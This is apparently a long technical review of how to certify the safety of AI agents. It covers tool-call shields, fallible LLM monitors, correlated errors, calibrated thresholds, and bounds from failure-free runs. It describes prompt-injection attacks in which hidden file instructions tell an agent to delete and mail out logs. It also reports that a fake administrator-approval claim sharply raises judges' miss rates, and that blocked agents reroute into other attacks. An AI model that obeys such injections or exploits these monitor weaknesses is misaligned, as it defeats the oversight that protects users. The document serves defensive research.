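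Baheri and Wei's main theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, every controller behind the shield has a risk of at most V_T(s₀) within T steps, where s₀ is the starting situation. They prove this by induction on the number of remaining steps. Even if a controller uses its full history and chooses at random, its risk at any step is an average over the permitted calls, which cannot exceed the maximum. If the confidence sets contain the true probabilities, the calculated maximum is at least as high as the true one.

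The confidence sets describe the environment and do not depend on the shield, so engineers can use the same logs to design the shield and to certify it. Baheri and Wei start by permitting everything, then remove one call in one situation at a time until the bound meets the budget. They prefer removals that reduce the risk a lot and interfere little with the task. This procedure can always meet the budget, because a shield that permits only HALT has no risk. Such a shield would be useless, so they also try to keep the task's goal reachable.

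### The grid test

Baheri and Wei compared the bound with the exact risk on a grid small enough to compute both. An agent had to cross a seven-by-seven grid without entering the nine cells in the middle, and 16 percent of its moves slipped. They built a shield from 12,000 logged episodes, with a risk budget of 10 percent over 16 steps. The certified bound on the risk was 0.072, and the true worst-case risk was 0.009. A controller designed to do as much harm as the shield allowed entered the middle cells in 1 percent of 40,000 episodes.

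They repeated the procedure with 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed below the bound every time. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, as they do on the grid by design. But the method is cautious, and the shield forbade about half of all moves. It would have forbidden about a quarter if the method could have used every observation instead of only the first n.

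### A hazard that the logs did not contain

The second test used a simulated file system, where the task was to obtain confirmation and then make an authorised change. One route to harm was to change the permissions of protected files before confirmation and then write to or delete them. Another was to delete a file elsewhere and then send data out. Baheri and Wei built five shields from logs of 4,000 episodes, in which a competent scripted agent never took either route. They then tested each shield with an adversarial controller.

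| Shield | Certified risk | Harm by the adversary | Combinations forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimated probabilities as exact | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids calls seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Uses Baheri and Wei's confidence sets | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

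The shield in the top row gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero, so it certified zero risk and blocked nothing. The certificate in the second row was correct because the scripted agent was safe, but it did not apply to the adversary. The four thousand clean runs showed only what one controller did, so they did not establish what the file system would allow another controller to do.

When the logs do not cover a call, Baheri and Wei's shield assumes that the call could have the worst outcome the engineers' list allows for it, so the shield blocked the dangerous routes even though the logs contained no accidents. But its bound of zero probably depends more on that list than on the frequencies in the logs. If the list had wrongly described a dangerous call as harmless, no quantity of clean logs would have corrected the error.

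### Seven controllers behind one shield

The same shield then filtered calls from seven controllers: the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 language models of different sizes, each run at two randomness settings. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the shield blocked a call, it prompted the model for another, and it stopped the task after four blocked calls in a row.

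Without the shield, the controllers were unsafe in between 0 and 84.7 percent of episodes. With it, none did harm in a total of 1,050 episodes. That count alone would show only that the average rate of harm is below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The theorem adds a reason to expect the same from untested controllers.

For the largest model, with seven billion parameters, the hidden instruction succeeded in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes without the shield and never succeeded with it. The model completed its task in 55.3 percent of episodes in both cases. The middle model's completion rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 percent with the shield. This model tended to change permissions too early, and when the shield refused the change, it went back and obtained the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model never completed the task at the less random setting, with or without the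 shield.

Filters do not always preserve performance this well. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of agents that carry out customer transactions, in which blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions still left agents completing fewer than 5 percent of tasks safely and correctly in most settings. The agents had found other unsafe routes. A shield that takes whole runs into account would have to block those routes too, which prevents the harm but may leave the agent unable to finish the task.

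These Qwen models are small and date from 2024. In principle this does not matter, since the theorem covers the worst possible controller, but it covers only the calls and facts in the formal model. A more capable agent may discover that a permitted call has an effect that no predicate records. For example, a permitted script might send mail.

### Whose certificate it is

Baheri and Wei write that the certificate "belongs to the *interface*, not the model". The calculation uses the predicates, the permitted calls, the confidence sets and the definition of harm, but not the language model. The certificate therefore still holds if the model changes, but not if a new tool is added. It also does not cover any single run, so an auditor checking one day's payments still needs the log for that day.

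### Testing the Markov assumption

A missing predicate can make the whole calculation wrong, so Baheri and Wei test the Markov assumption on logs. If the assumption holds, the previous situation should not affect what happens next once the current situation and call are known. They found no such effect in any of the combinations they could test, 160 on the grid and 15 in the file system. When they removed the confirmation predicate, the test detected a problem in four of seven combinations.

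The test can refute a set of predicates but never confirm it. It examines only combinations that occur often in the logs, and it detects only the influence of the previous situation, so it could miss the effect of something that happened ten steps earlier. Looking further back requires far more data. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous action into account, no combination in the grid had enough observations.

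They also calculated how much a violation can add to the risk. Let η be the largest total difference that the hidden history can make to the probabilities of the next situation. As in the earlier example, a probability of up to η/2 can move from the safest outcome to the most harmful one, so each step adds at most η/2 to the risk, and T steps add at most Tη/2.

For ten calls, an η of 0.01 adds up to five percentage points, which would use up the entire risk budget of the file-system test. The largest difference measured there was 0.08, which would add 40 points. Chance could explain it, because shuffled data often produced differences close to that size and occasionally as high as 0.20. But with that much noise, the test was very unlikely to detect an η of 0.01. Support for the assumption therefore has to come mainly from engineers who understand the tools and can explain why no other fact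 matters.

Repairing the predicates after a failed test also conflicts with the theorem's assumption that the engineers chose them without looking at the certification logs. Baheri and Wei recommend separate logs for development and certification.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious version of this approach. An AI system would come with three components: a world model that describes how its actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof could also bound the probability of harm.

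Baheri and Wei's method has the same structure as the guaranteed safe AI programme, on a small scale. The predicates and confidence sets are the world model, the list of harmful situations is the specification, and robust value iteration is the verifier. Ray likewise describes recent systems that enforce rules on agents' tool calls as instances of that programme.

Later work by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues and by Baheri and Wei replaces the single world model with a set of models that probably contains the true one. Engineers no longer need to know the exact probabilities, but they still need to know which facts matter.

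Specifications also remain difficult to get right. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which language models translated ordinary-language descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 25 to 34 percent of the translations had the right meaning. A verifier would not detect such an error, because it would correctly prove that the system meets the wrong specification.

The proposal's supporters can reply that a guarantee with explicit assumptions is better than none, because other people can examine and challenge those assumptions. This is a good argument for file permissions and payments, where a few facts largely determine what a call does, but it is much weaker when the harm depends on people. For example, whether a persuasive email from the office assistant leads to a ruinous investment depends on the reader, and no list of tool outcomes describes how the reader will react.

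## When the monitor makes mistakes or changes what the agent does

The language model that judges whether the office assistant's mail contains confidential text will sometimes be wrong, so a passed check makes it more probable that a run kept the rule but does not establish it. A monitor's miss rate β is the share of violations it passes, and its false-alarm rate α is the share of compliant cases it flags.

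### What a passed check is worth

Suppose that 1 percent of the assistant's runs leak confidential text, and that the monitor misses 10 percent of leaking runs and flags 5 percent of compliant ones. In 100,000 runs, the expected numbers are:

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking runs | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Compliant runs | 94,050 | 4,950 | 99,000 |
| All runs | 94,150 | 5,850 | 100,000 |

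About 0.11 percent of the passed runs leaked, so the check reduces the risk roughly ninefold. Only 15 percent of the flagged runs leaked, which means a human reviewer would see more than five false alarms for every leak.

If q is the share of runs that violate the rule, then

Pr(violation | passed) = qβ / [qβ + (1 − q)(1 − α)].

The result depends on q, which varies with the agent and its tasks. If 10 percent of all runs leaked, 1.2 percent of the runs this monitor passed would have leaked.

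The share of flagged runs, f, can help to estimate q. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the notation used here, it is

q = (f − α) / (1 − α − β).

In the example, f is 5.85 percent, and the formula correctly gives 1 percent. But this estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true α were 4 percent instead of 5, the same flags would imply that 2.2 percent of runs leak. The estimate is much less sensitive to the miss rate, since a β of 20 percent would change it only to 1.1 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for rare violations in general.

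*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this relation to test whether a failure rate is below a limit. It estimates the judge's error rates from a small set of cases with known answers and adjusts the limit accordingly. To show that fewer than 1 percent of the assistant's runs leak, the operator would have to show that the monitor flags fewer than 5.85 percent of them.

### Violations that the monitor never detects

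Suppose a monitor has flagged none of 1,000 runs. With 95 percent confidence, at most about 0.3 percent of runs contain a violation that the monitor would flag. This limits only the violation rate times the detection rate, q(1 − β), so the violation rate itself could be much higher if the monitor misses many violations.

| Share of violations the monitor detects | Violation rate compatible with 1,000 unflagged runs |
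|---|---|
| 90% | Up to 0.33% |
| 50% | Up to 0.6% |
| 10% | Up to 3% |
| 0% | Any |

An average detection rate can hide a kind of violation that the monitor never detects. Suppose nine in ten of the assistant's leaks are attached files, which the monitor always catches, and the rest are paraphrases, which it always misses. Its detection rate is 90 percent. If the operator then stops the assistant from attaching confidential files, only the paraphrases remain. The detection rate falls to zero, and the record shows no violations even though the assistant is still leaking information.

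Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found such a gap in the monitor for an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. For example, the agent mishandled customers' confirmations or lost track of what was in the cart.

The language model that judged a set of 220 conversations wrote 114 notes that described a confirmation or cart defect. Its scoring form had no category for these defects, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The gate did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed technical check.

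No statistical correction can recover the true defect rate from this gate's record, because the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes 0 divided by 0 when a monitor misses every violation and raises no false alarms. A long record without flags is a reason to test the monitor on known violations. A monitor with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would have only a 0.6 percent chance of passing 100 compliant runs in a row.

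### Monitors with the same blind spots

If two monitors each miss 10 percent of violations and their errors are independent, using both reduces misses to 1 percent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this reasoning on 1,119 actions by AI agents, of which 560 should have been blocked. The monitors were four language models and a set of 174 rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns.

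| Pair of monitors | Joint miss rate if independent | Observed joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models that each miss 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules that miss 13.4% and a language model that misses 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two language models together missed almost five times as many dangerous actions as multiplication predicts. Yang also expresses the result as the number of independent monitors that would do equally well:

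n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates).

The two language models count as about 1.3 monitors, and the rules with one language model as about 2.1. This is partly because some actions are hard for every language model to judge, but estimates of how much this explains ranged from 32 to 62 percent, depending on how Yang measured difficulty.

The result for the rules is encouraging, but it is based on only seven joint misses, and a formal test did not establish independence. On a separate set of cloud and infrastructure tasks, the rules missed 53 percent of the dangerous actions. Nobody in this study tried to evade the monitors, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

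A monitor's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much it catches that other monitors miss. When Yang extended the rules, their miss rate fell by a fifth, but they caught no additional action that any group of three language models had missed.

Using models from different companies may not make the monitors' errors much more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined language models that choose the better of two answers. Six leading models counted as only about 1.9 independent judges on one benchmark, and models from different providers shared errors about as much as models from the same provider. Adding five open-weight models, which made somewhat different errors, raised the figure to 3.8. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so replacing both monitors with more accurate ones could make them less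 independent.

Without measurements of joint errors, an operator has only wide bounds on the monitors' combined error rates. Ray gives these bounds for a filter that blocks an action if any monitor flags it. Two monitors that each miss 10.5 percent of violations could both miss the same violation between 0 and 10.5 percent of the time. If each also has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, together they wrongly block between 5 and 10 percent of compliant actions. Agreement between the monitors doesn't show where in these ranges the true rates fall, because monitors that consistently make the same errors don't contradict each other (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

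### Errors over a whole run

When a monitor checks each action, the chance of a miss grows over the run, just as the total risk grows when a shield allows a little at each step. If all H steps of a run are violations, and the monitor misses each with probability β independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

For a miss rate of 1 percent and 50 steps, this is about 39 percent. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that its filter wrongly allows less than 2 percent in production use. If that means 2 percent of violating actions, the figure for 50 steps is about 64 percent.

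These figures describe an agent that tries to break the rule at every step, for example because an attacker controls it. If each step has only a 2 percent chance of being a violation, the risk falls to about 1 percent over 50 steps with a 1 percent miss rate. False alarms are then the greater problem. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per step, 92 percent of fully compliant 50-step runs would have at least one action blocked.

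The calculation also depends on the monitor's errors being independent, but here shared errors reduce the risk. If the monitor either misses every violation in a run or catches them all, the chance of at least one miss stays at 1 percent. However the errors at different steps are related, that chance cannot exceed the sum of the separate risks, which is 50 percent in this example.

### A certificate for a fallible judge

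Ray uses this sum to turn a judge's scores into a certificate. The judge gives each proposed action a risk score, and the filter blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. The aim is to keep the chance of an unsafe run of H steps at or below a target δ. Ray sets the threshold by conformal calibration, a method that needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution:

1. Collect n actions that are known to violate the rule, and have the judge score them.
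2. Calculate k = (n + 1)δ/H, rounded down.
3. Block every action that scores at least as high as the k-th lowest of the n scores. If k is 0, block every action.

The method assumes that violating actions in deployment are exchangeable with the collected examples, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. A new violation is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the scores are ranked. The filter lets it through only if it ranks among the lowest k, which happens with probability at most k/(n + 1), no more than δ/H. Adding the risks over H steps gives a total of at most δ, whether or not the errors are independent.

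Dividing the target by H makes the method demanding. A 10 percent risk over 50 steps allows a miss rate of only 0.2 percent per step. With 999 examples, k is 2, so the filter blocks everything that scores at least as high as the second-lowest known violation. With fewer than 499 examples, k is 0 and the filter blocks everything, so the certificate would still be true but the assistant could do nothing.

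Ray also gives a version that treats a whole run as one example. It records the lowest score of any violation in the run, since that violation is the most likely to get through, and calibrates on these values with the full target δ. For a 10 percent risk, it needs at least nine runs, however many steps they have. But it makes a stronger assumption, that whole runs in deployment are exchangeable with those used for calibration.

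Both guarantees are averages over the possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold whose risk exceeds δ. They also fail if violations in deployment look different from the examples. Ray tested this by adding a short claim of administrator approval to the text shown to the judges. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, it rose from 23 to 80 percent.

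If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at each step, the bound becomes δ + Hη. Calibrating to a stricter target can compensate only if someone has proved that η is smaller than δ/H. In the 50-step example, η would have to be below 0.2 percentage points. Tests with a few attacks cannot establish this limit, since a different attack may work better.

### Calibration results for 23 judges

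Ray tried the single-action version on 23 judges, including open models, commercial models and dedicated safety classifiers. The test material was 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. Ray repeatedly split the material in half, set each judge's threshold on one half and tested it on the other.

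With a target of 5 percent, the filter blocked everything for all 23 judges because there were too few examples. Half of 35 is at most 18, and 5 percent of 19 is less than one, so k was 0 regardless of the judge's quality.

Across four targets, there were 92 combinations of judge and target:

- In 24, the filter blocked everything.
- In 26, the miss rate met the target even at the upper end of its confidence interval.
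- In the other 42, the measured miss rate met the target but the upper end of the interval did not.

A monitor could also meet the target but block most ordinary requests. With a target of 10 percent, Gemma-2-9B missed only 1 percent of the violations but blocked 78 percent of the ordinary requests. With a target of 20 percent, it missed about 14 percent of the violations, and the upper end of the interval was 26 percent.

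A judge that separates violations from compliant calls well can meet the same target while blocking far fewer compliant calls. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, where violations were easier to recognise, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model missed 6 percent of violations at the 10 percent target and blocked only 3 percent of compliant calls. Both tests covered only single actions. Certifying a 50-step run would need far more examples, or whole runs to calibrate on.

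### Blocking changes the next proposal

The calculations so far treat the proposed actions as fixed, but a filter also affects what the agent proposes next. If the filter blocks an email with a confidential attachment, the agent might abandon the task, ask the user for permission or paste the attachment's text into a calendar invitation.

Ray proves that it may be impossible to tell from logs recorded without a filter which of these will happen. The proof uses two systems that each run for at most two steps, and a judge that gives every action the same score. In both systems, the first proposal is a violation with probability ½. If the first proposal takes effect, the second is always compliant, so the two systems produce identical logs when there is no filter.

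Systems A and B differ only after a block. System A then always behaves safely, whereas System B makes a new proposal that is a violation with probability ½. To rule out all harm, a filter must block the first proposal in both systems, because the judge cannot distinguish good proposals from bad ones. It can then allow everything in System A, but must also block the second proposal in System B. It therefore blocks an average of half a compliant action per run in System A and one in System B. No analysis of the unfiltered logs and the judge's scores could reveal this difference.

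Shields with a correct model of the environment do not have this safety problem. Baheri and Wei's bound, for example, covers every sequence of permitted calls, including whatever an agent tries after a block. If the judge is fallible, however, each block can give the agent another chance to get a violation through. If the assistant tries four versions of a forbidden email and the judge has an independent 10 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 34 percent.

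A filter can be tested by replaying old logs if a block ends the run, because, as *SafeMCP* (2026) notes, such a filter only cuts a recorded run short. A filter that lets the agent continue after a block has to be tested with the agent running.

### The same attacks with and without a filter

Ray ran such a test with a small Qwen agent on AgentDojo's banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, with hidden instructions meant to redirect it. The agent attempted 949 combinations of task and attack without a filter, and again with each of two filters. One filter used a three-billion-parameter judge. The other used a seven-billion-parameter judge and a higher threshold for blocking.

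| | No filter | 3B judge | 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The filter with the smaller judge stopped most attacks, largely because it blocked most calls. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a filter, this filter blocked 85 percent of calls and reduced the share of completed tasks from 26 to 16 percent. With the larger judge, the reduction in attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

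Totals can hide attacks that succeed only when a filter is present, so Ray reran the 389 combinations from the three areas where attacks had worked and compared each outcome with and without the filter. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the filter and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22, so the filter had little net effect.

Ray takes the 5 and the 22 cases as proof that blocking redirected the agent into other attacks. That is plausible, but some of these cases may be due to chance. Without a filter, the same 389 combinations produced 45 successful attacks in the original test and 38 in the rerun, so at least seven outcomes changed for reasons other than blocking. Repeated runs without a filter would show how many such changes to expect. The mathematical result does not depend on this experiment.

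*AgentGuard* (2026) reports a more favourable balance for a filter on a coding agent. Reviewers of 300 runs found that the filter prevented an abnormal action in 129 and introduced one in 7. In 55 runs, the filter also caused the agent to leave some harmless work undone, often because the agent gave up after a block when it could safely have continued.

### When a blocked agent recovers

A block can also help an agent complete its task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied customer service agents for a simulated airline whose booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78 percent of the tasks that an agent based on GPT-4o mini failed, the database ended up wrong without any error message.

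They added four gates, which are short programs that compare a proposed change with the policy and the current database. One gate checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. If a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The share of successful runs rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and repeating the experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same improvement. The share of tasks that the agent would complete five times out of five rose from 8 to 26 percent.

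Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked at least one call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. On the other 24, it rose by five percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The gates varied greatly in accuracy. All 161 blocks by the cancellation gate were correct, and this gate accounted for nearly all the improvement. The gate for baggage rules was correct in only 2 of 42 cases, because it mostly blocked changes that the correct solution required.

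Reddy and colleagues do not claim that a block guarantees recovery. On one task, the agent repeatedly ran into the same gate and failed all five attempts. The gates raised the success rate of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but that result has not been repeated, and the model did worse with the gates on three tasks. In a retail test where the tools already refused forbidden changes, gates did not improve results.

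Part of the benefit may come from explaining why a call was blocked rather than from blocking it. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of their filter, using five Qwen models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. One version only told the agent that a call had not gone through, and the other also named the broken rule and gave a hint. With the explanation, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of blocked actions that the agent later carried out properly, for example after obtaining the customer's consent, rose from 5.5 to 9.1 percent.

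Recovery in this sense was therefore rare, although some of the blocked actions were ones that should never happen. Without a filter, the models completed 72.7 percent of tasks and made at least 33 forbidden changes. When the filter explained its refusals, they made no forbidden changes and completed 70.9 percent of tasks, which was not significantly different. When it refused without explanation, the completion rate fell to 68.9 percent, a significant drop.

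These results are compatible with Ray's. A precise rule that blocks a few real mistakes leaves the agent free to find the correct action, whereas a judge that blocks 78 percent of calls often leaves it with nothing useful to do. Zhang, Kweon and Han found both effects with their own gates in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026). On the airline tasks, a gate raised the success rate of a large Qwen model from 39 to 54 percent but changed nothing for a smaller one that rarely broke the policy. On another benchmark, the gate had to judge from free text whether an action was due, and enforcing that judgement made the smaller model do worse than with no gate.

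When a filter blocks violations, a clean record does not show whether the agent has stopped attempting them. In one set of tests in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82 percent, but violations took effect at a rate of only 41 percent because the surrounding software blocked the rest.

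## From a count of certified runs to a failure rate

Suppose the office assistant has finished 1,050 runs, each with a certificate that it broke none of the three rules. To work out how often future runs might break one, its operator needs four premises:

1. The verdicts are right, so every certified run really complied.
2. The count leaves out no run, including runs that failed or that somebody stopped early.
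3. The runs are independent, and each has the same probability p of breaking a rule.
4. Future runs come from the same source, meaning the same system with the same operational profile (the distribution of tasks, inputs and surroundings).

It then follows, with 95 percent confidence, that p is at most about 0.29 percent. The certificates themselves support only the first premise.

### The bound for zero failures

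If a run fails with probability p, it is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit u is the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5 percent:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small u the logarithm of 1 − u is close to −u. The limit is therefore approximately 3/n.

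| Clean runs | Upper limit on p | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 150 | 1.98% | 2% |
| 1,050 | 0.285% | 0.286% |
| About 3 million | One in a million | One in a million |

The limit on the failure rate is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many runs. A single failure among the 1,050 runs would raise the limit to about 0.45 percent.

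*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test in which a method for evaluating AI systems gave no false signals on 20 components. The method passed because the upper limit on its false-positive rate, 13.9 percent, was below the 20 percent tolerance fixed in advance. The paper adds that the method could still give false positives, and that the limit applies only to the kinds of component tested.

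### What the confidence level means

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95 percent confidence level describes the test. If the failure rate p were above 0.29 percent, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. This does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that p is below 0.29 percent.

The two readings can differ greatly. Suppose that 99 of every 100 assistants on the market fail in 1 percent of their runs, and the other one never fails. After 299 clean runs, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on an assistant's failure rate is just below 1 percent. A faulty assistant has a 5 percent chance of 299 clean runs, but faulty assistants are so common that they make up 83 percent of those with that record. If a buyer picks one of these assistants, the claim that its failure rate is below the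 limit is probably false, even though it was made with "95 percent confidence".

To give a probability for p itself, the operator needs a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of p was before the runs. With a uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the probability that p is at most u after n clean runs is 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ⁺¹. The resulting limit is nearly the same as before. For self-driving cars, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) found that the two methods differ by exactly one mile of test driving. Other priors can give very different answers when there are no failures, so both papers develop conservative methods that need only part of a prior.

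### Which runs to count

An incomplete count can make a bad system look good. An assistant that fails in 1 percent of its runs has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If its developer tries 20 batches of 300, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one batch has no failures. Somebody who saw only that batch would compute an upper limit of 1 percent on the failure rate, with no sign that anything was wrong. The same happens if the developer restarts the count after each failure without changing the assistant.

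Repeating tasks can also inflate the count. Suppose the 1,050 runs consist of 105 tasks, each repeated ten times, and the task alone determines whether the assistant fails. Then only 105 trials are independent, and the limit rises from 0.29 percent to 2.8 percent. Differences in difficulty between tasks don't cause this problem if each run's task is drawn independently from the operational profile. In that case, p is the average failure rate over the profile.

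Published results often make it hard to tell what the count refers to. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits reports of zero or near-zero outcomes from several AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the formula. Some results had no count, and "0%" may not mean zero failures, since four failures in 1,000 also round to 0%. The audit used the earliest suitable document from each developer, so it does not show how common these problems are.

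Baheri and Wei tested seven controllers behind one shield, with 150 episodes each, for a total of 1,050. The limit of 0.29 percent applies only to the controllers' average failure rate, and the limit for each controller is 2 percent. If six of them never failed and the seventh failed in 2 percent of its episodes, the average would still be 0.29 percent. An operator who deploys just one of the seven should therefore use the 2 percent limit if the episode counts are the only evidence.

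### From a rate to the next runs

An operator may care less about p than about whether the next thousand runs will all be clean. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next N runs are clean after n clean ones is the ratio of two averages over all values of p:

∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᴺ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1).

After 1,050 clean runs, this gives:

| Next runs | Chance that all are clean |
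|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,050 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

A record that makes the next run look very safe therefore gives only even odds of getting through another period of the same length without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, derived the equivalent rule for software that runs continuously. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further t is t₀/(t₀ + t).

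Their rule also depends on a prior that represents near-total ignorance, which they admit is unrealistic. Engineers usually know something about a product before they test it. But prior knowledge has to be very strong to make up for a short test. In one of their examples, an observer wants to conclude after 1,000 failure-free hours that the software has an even chance of surviving a million more. The observer must start with a 46 percent belief that it would survive a million hours, so the test contributes almost nothing.

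### Why very low rates are out of reach

Littlewood and Strigini considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Such a strict requirement can make sense because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that barely met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years. By the even-odds rule, an observer with no other evidence would need to see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to infer a 50 percent chance of a billion more.

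Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but engineers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems.

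The target for cars is easier but still demanding. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. For that rate, the zero-failure formula gives 275 million miles at 95 percent confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

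That is the best case. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20 percent, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and cause about 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Rarer events take more miles to measure, and the events that matter most are the rarest.

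Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Reliability growth models use the times between successive failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's data sets, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, and each remaining fault takes longer to find and improves reliability less when fixed. Butler and Finelli extrapolated such a trend for six programs to the reliability that aviation requires, and they estimated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, in which case the earlier clean runs no longer describe the program.

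The limit these calculations imply depends on the system. Butler and Finelli note that a system that receives only one input a day could meet the aviation target after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. An aircraft's flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second, so they could not be tested this quickly. An office assistant is closer to the first system. If a simulated run takes five minutes, 1,000 copies could complete three million runs in about ten days, enough for a limit of one in a million.

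But such a test would make the other premises harder to satisfy. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, observe that fast computers have made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt is then about the test equipment and the program that judges the results. If the program judging the assistant's runs had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, someone would have to review about 30,000 flagged runs to confirm that none was a violation. The simulated mailbox would also have to contain the one-in-a-million situations in the right proportion.

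They reject the hard numerical limits that other writers have attributed to them. How much engineers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. But they found that requirements had become stricter faster than testing had improved. A proposed British nuclear reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the target for Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

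### How much a clean safety test can show

The same arithmetic applies to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs from an AI model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how well a clean result distinguishes a given harm rate p from half that rate. The odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

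AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 harmful prompts. If the two candidate failure rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, a clean result on all 520 reduces the odds favoring the higher rate about fourteenfold. If the rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, it reduces those odds by only 23 percent. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 0.0014 percent and the lower rate is half of it.

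In this comparison, a single harmful output in 520 prompts is evidence for the lower harm rate, because a rate of 1 percent would produce about five. It is still a reason to investigate, since it proves that the model can produce that output.

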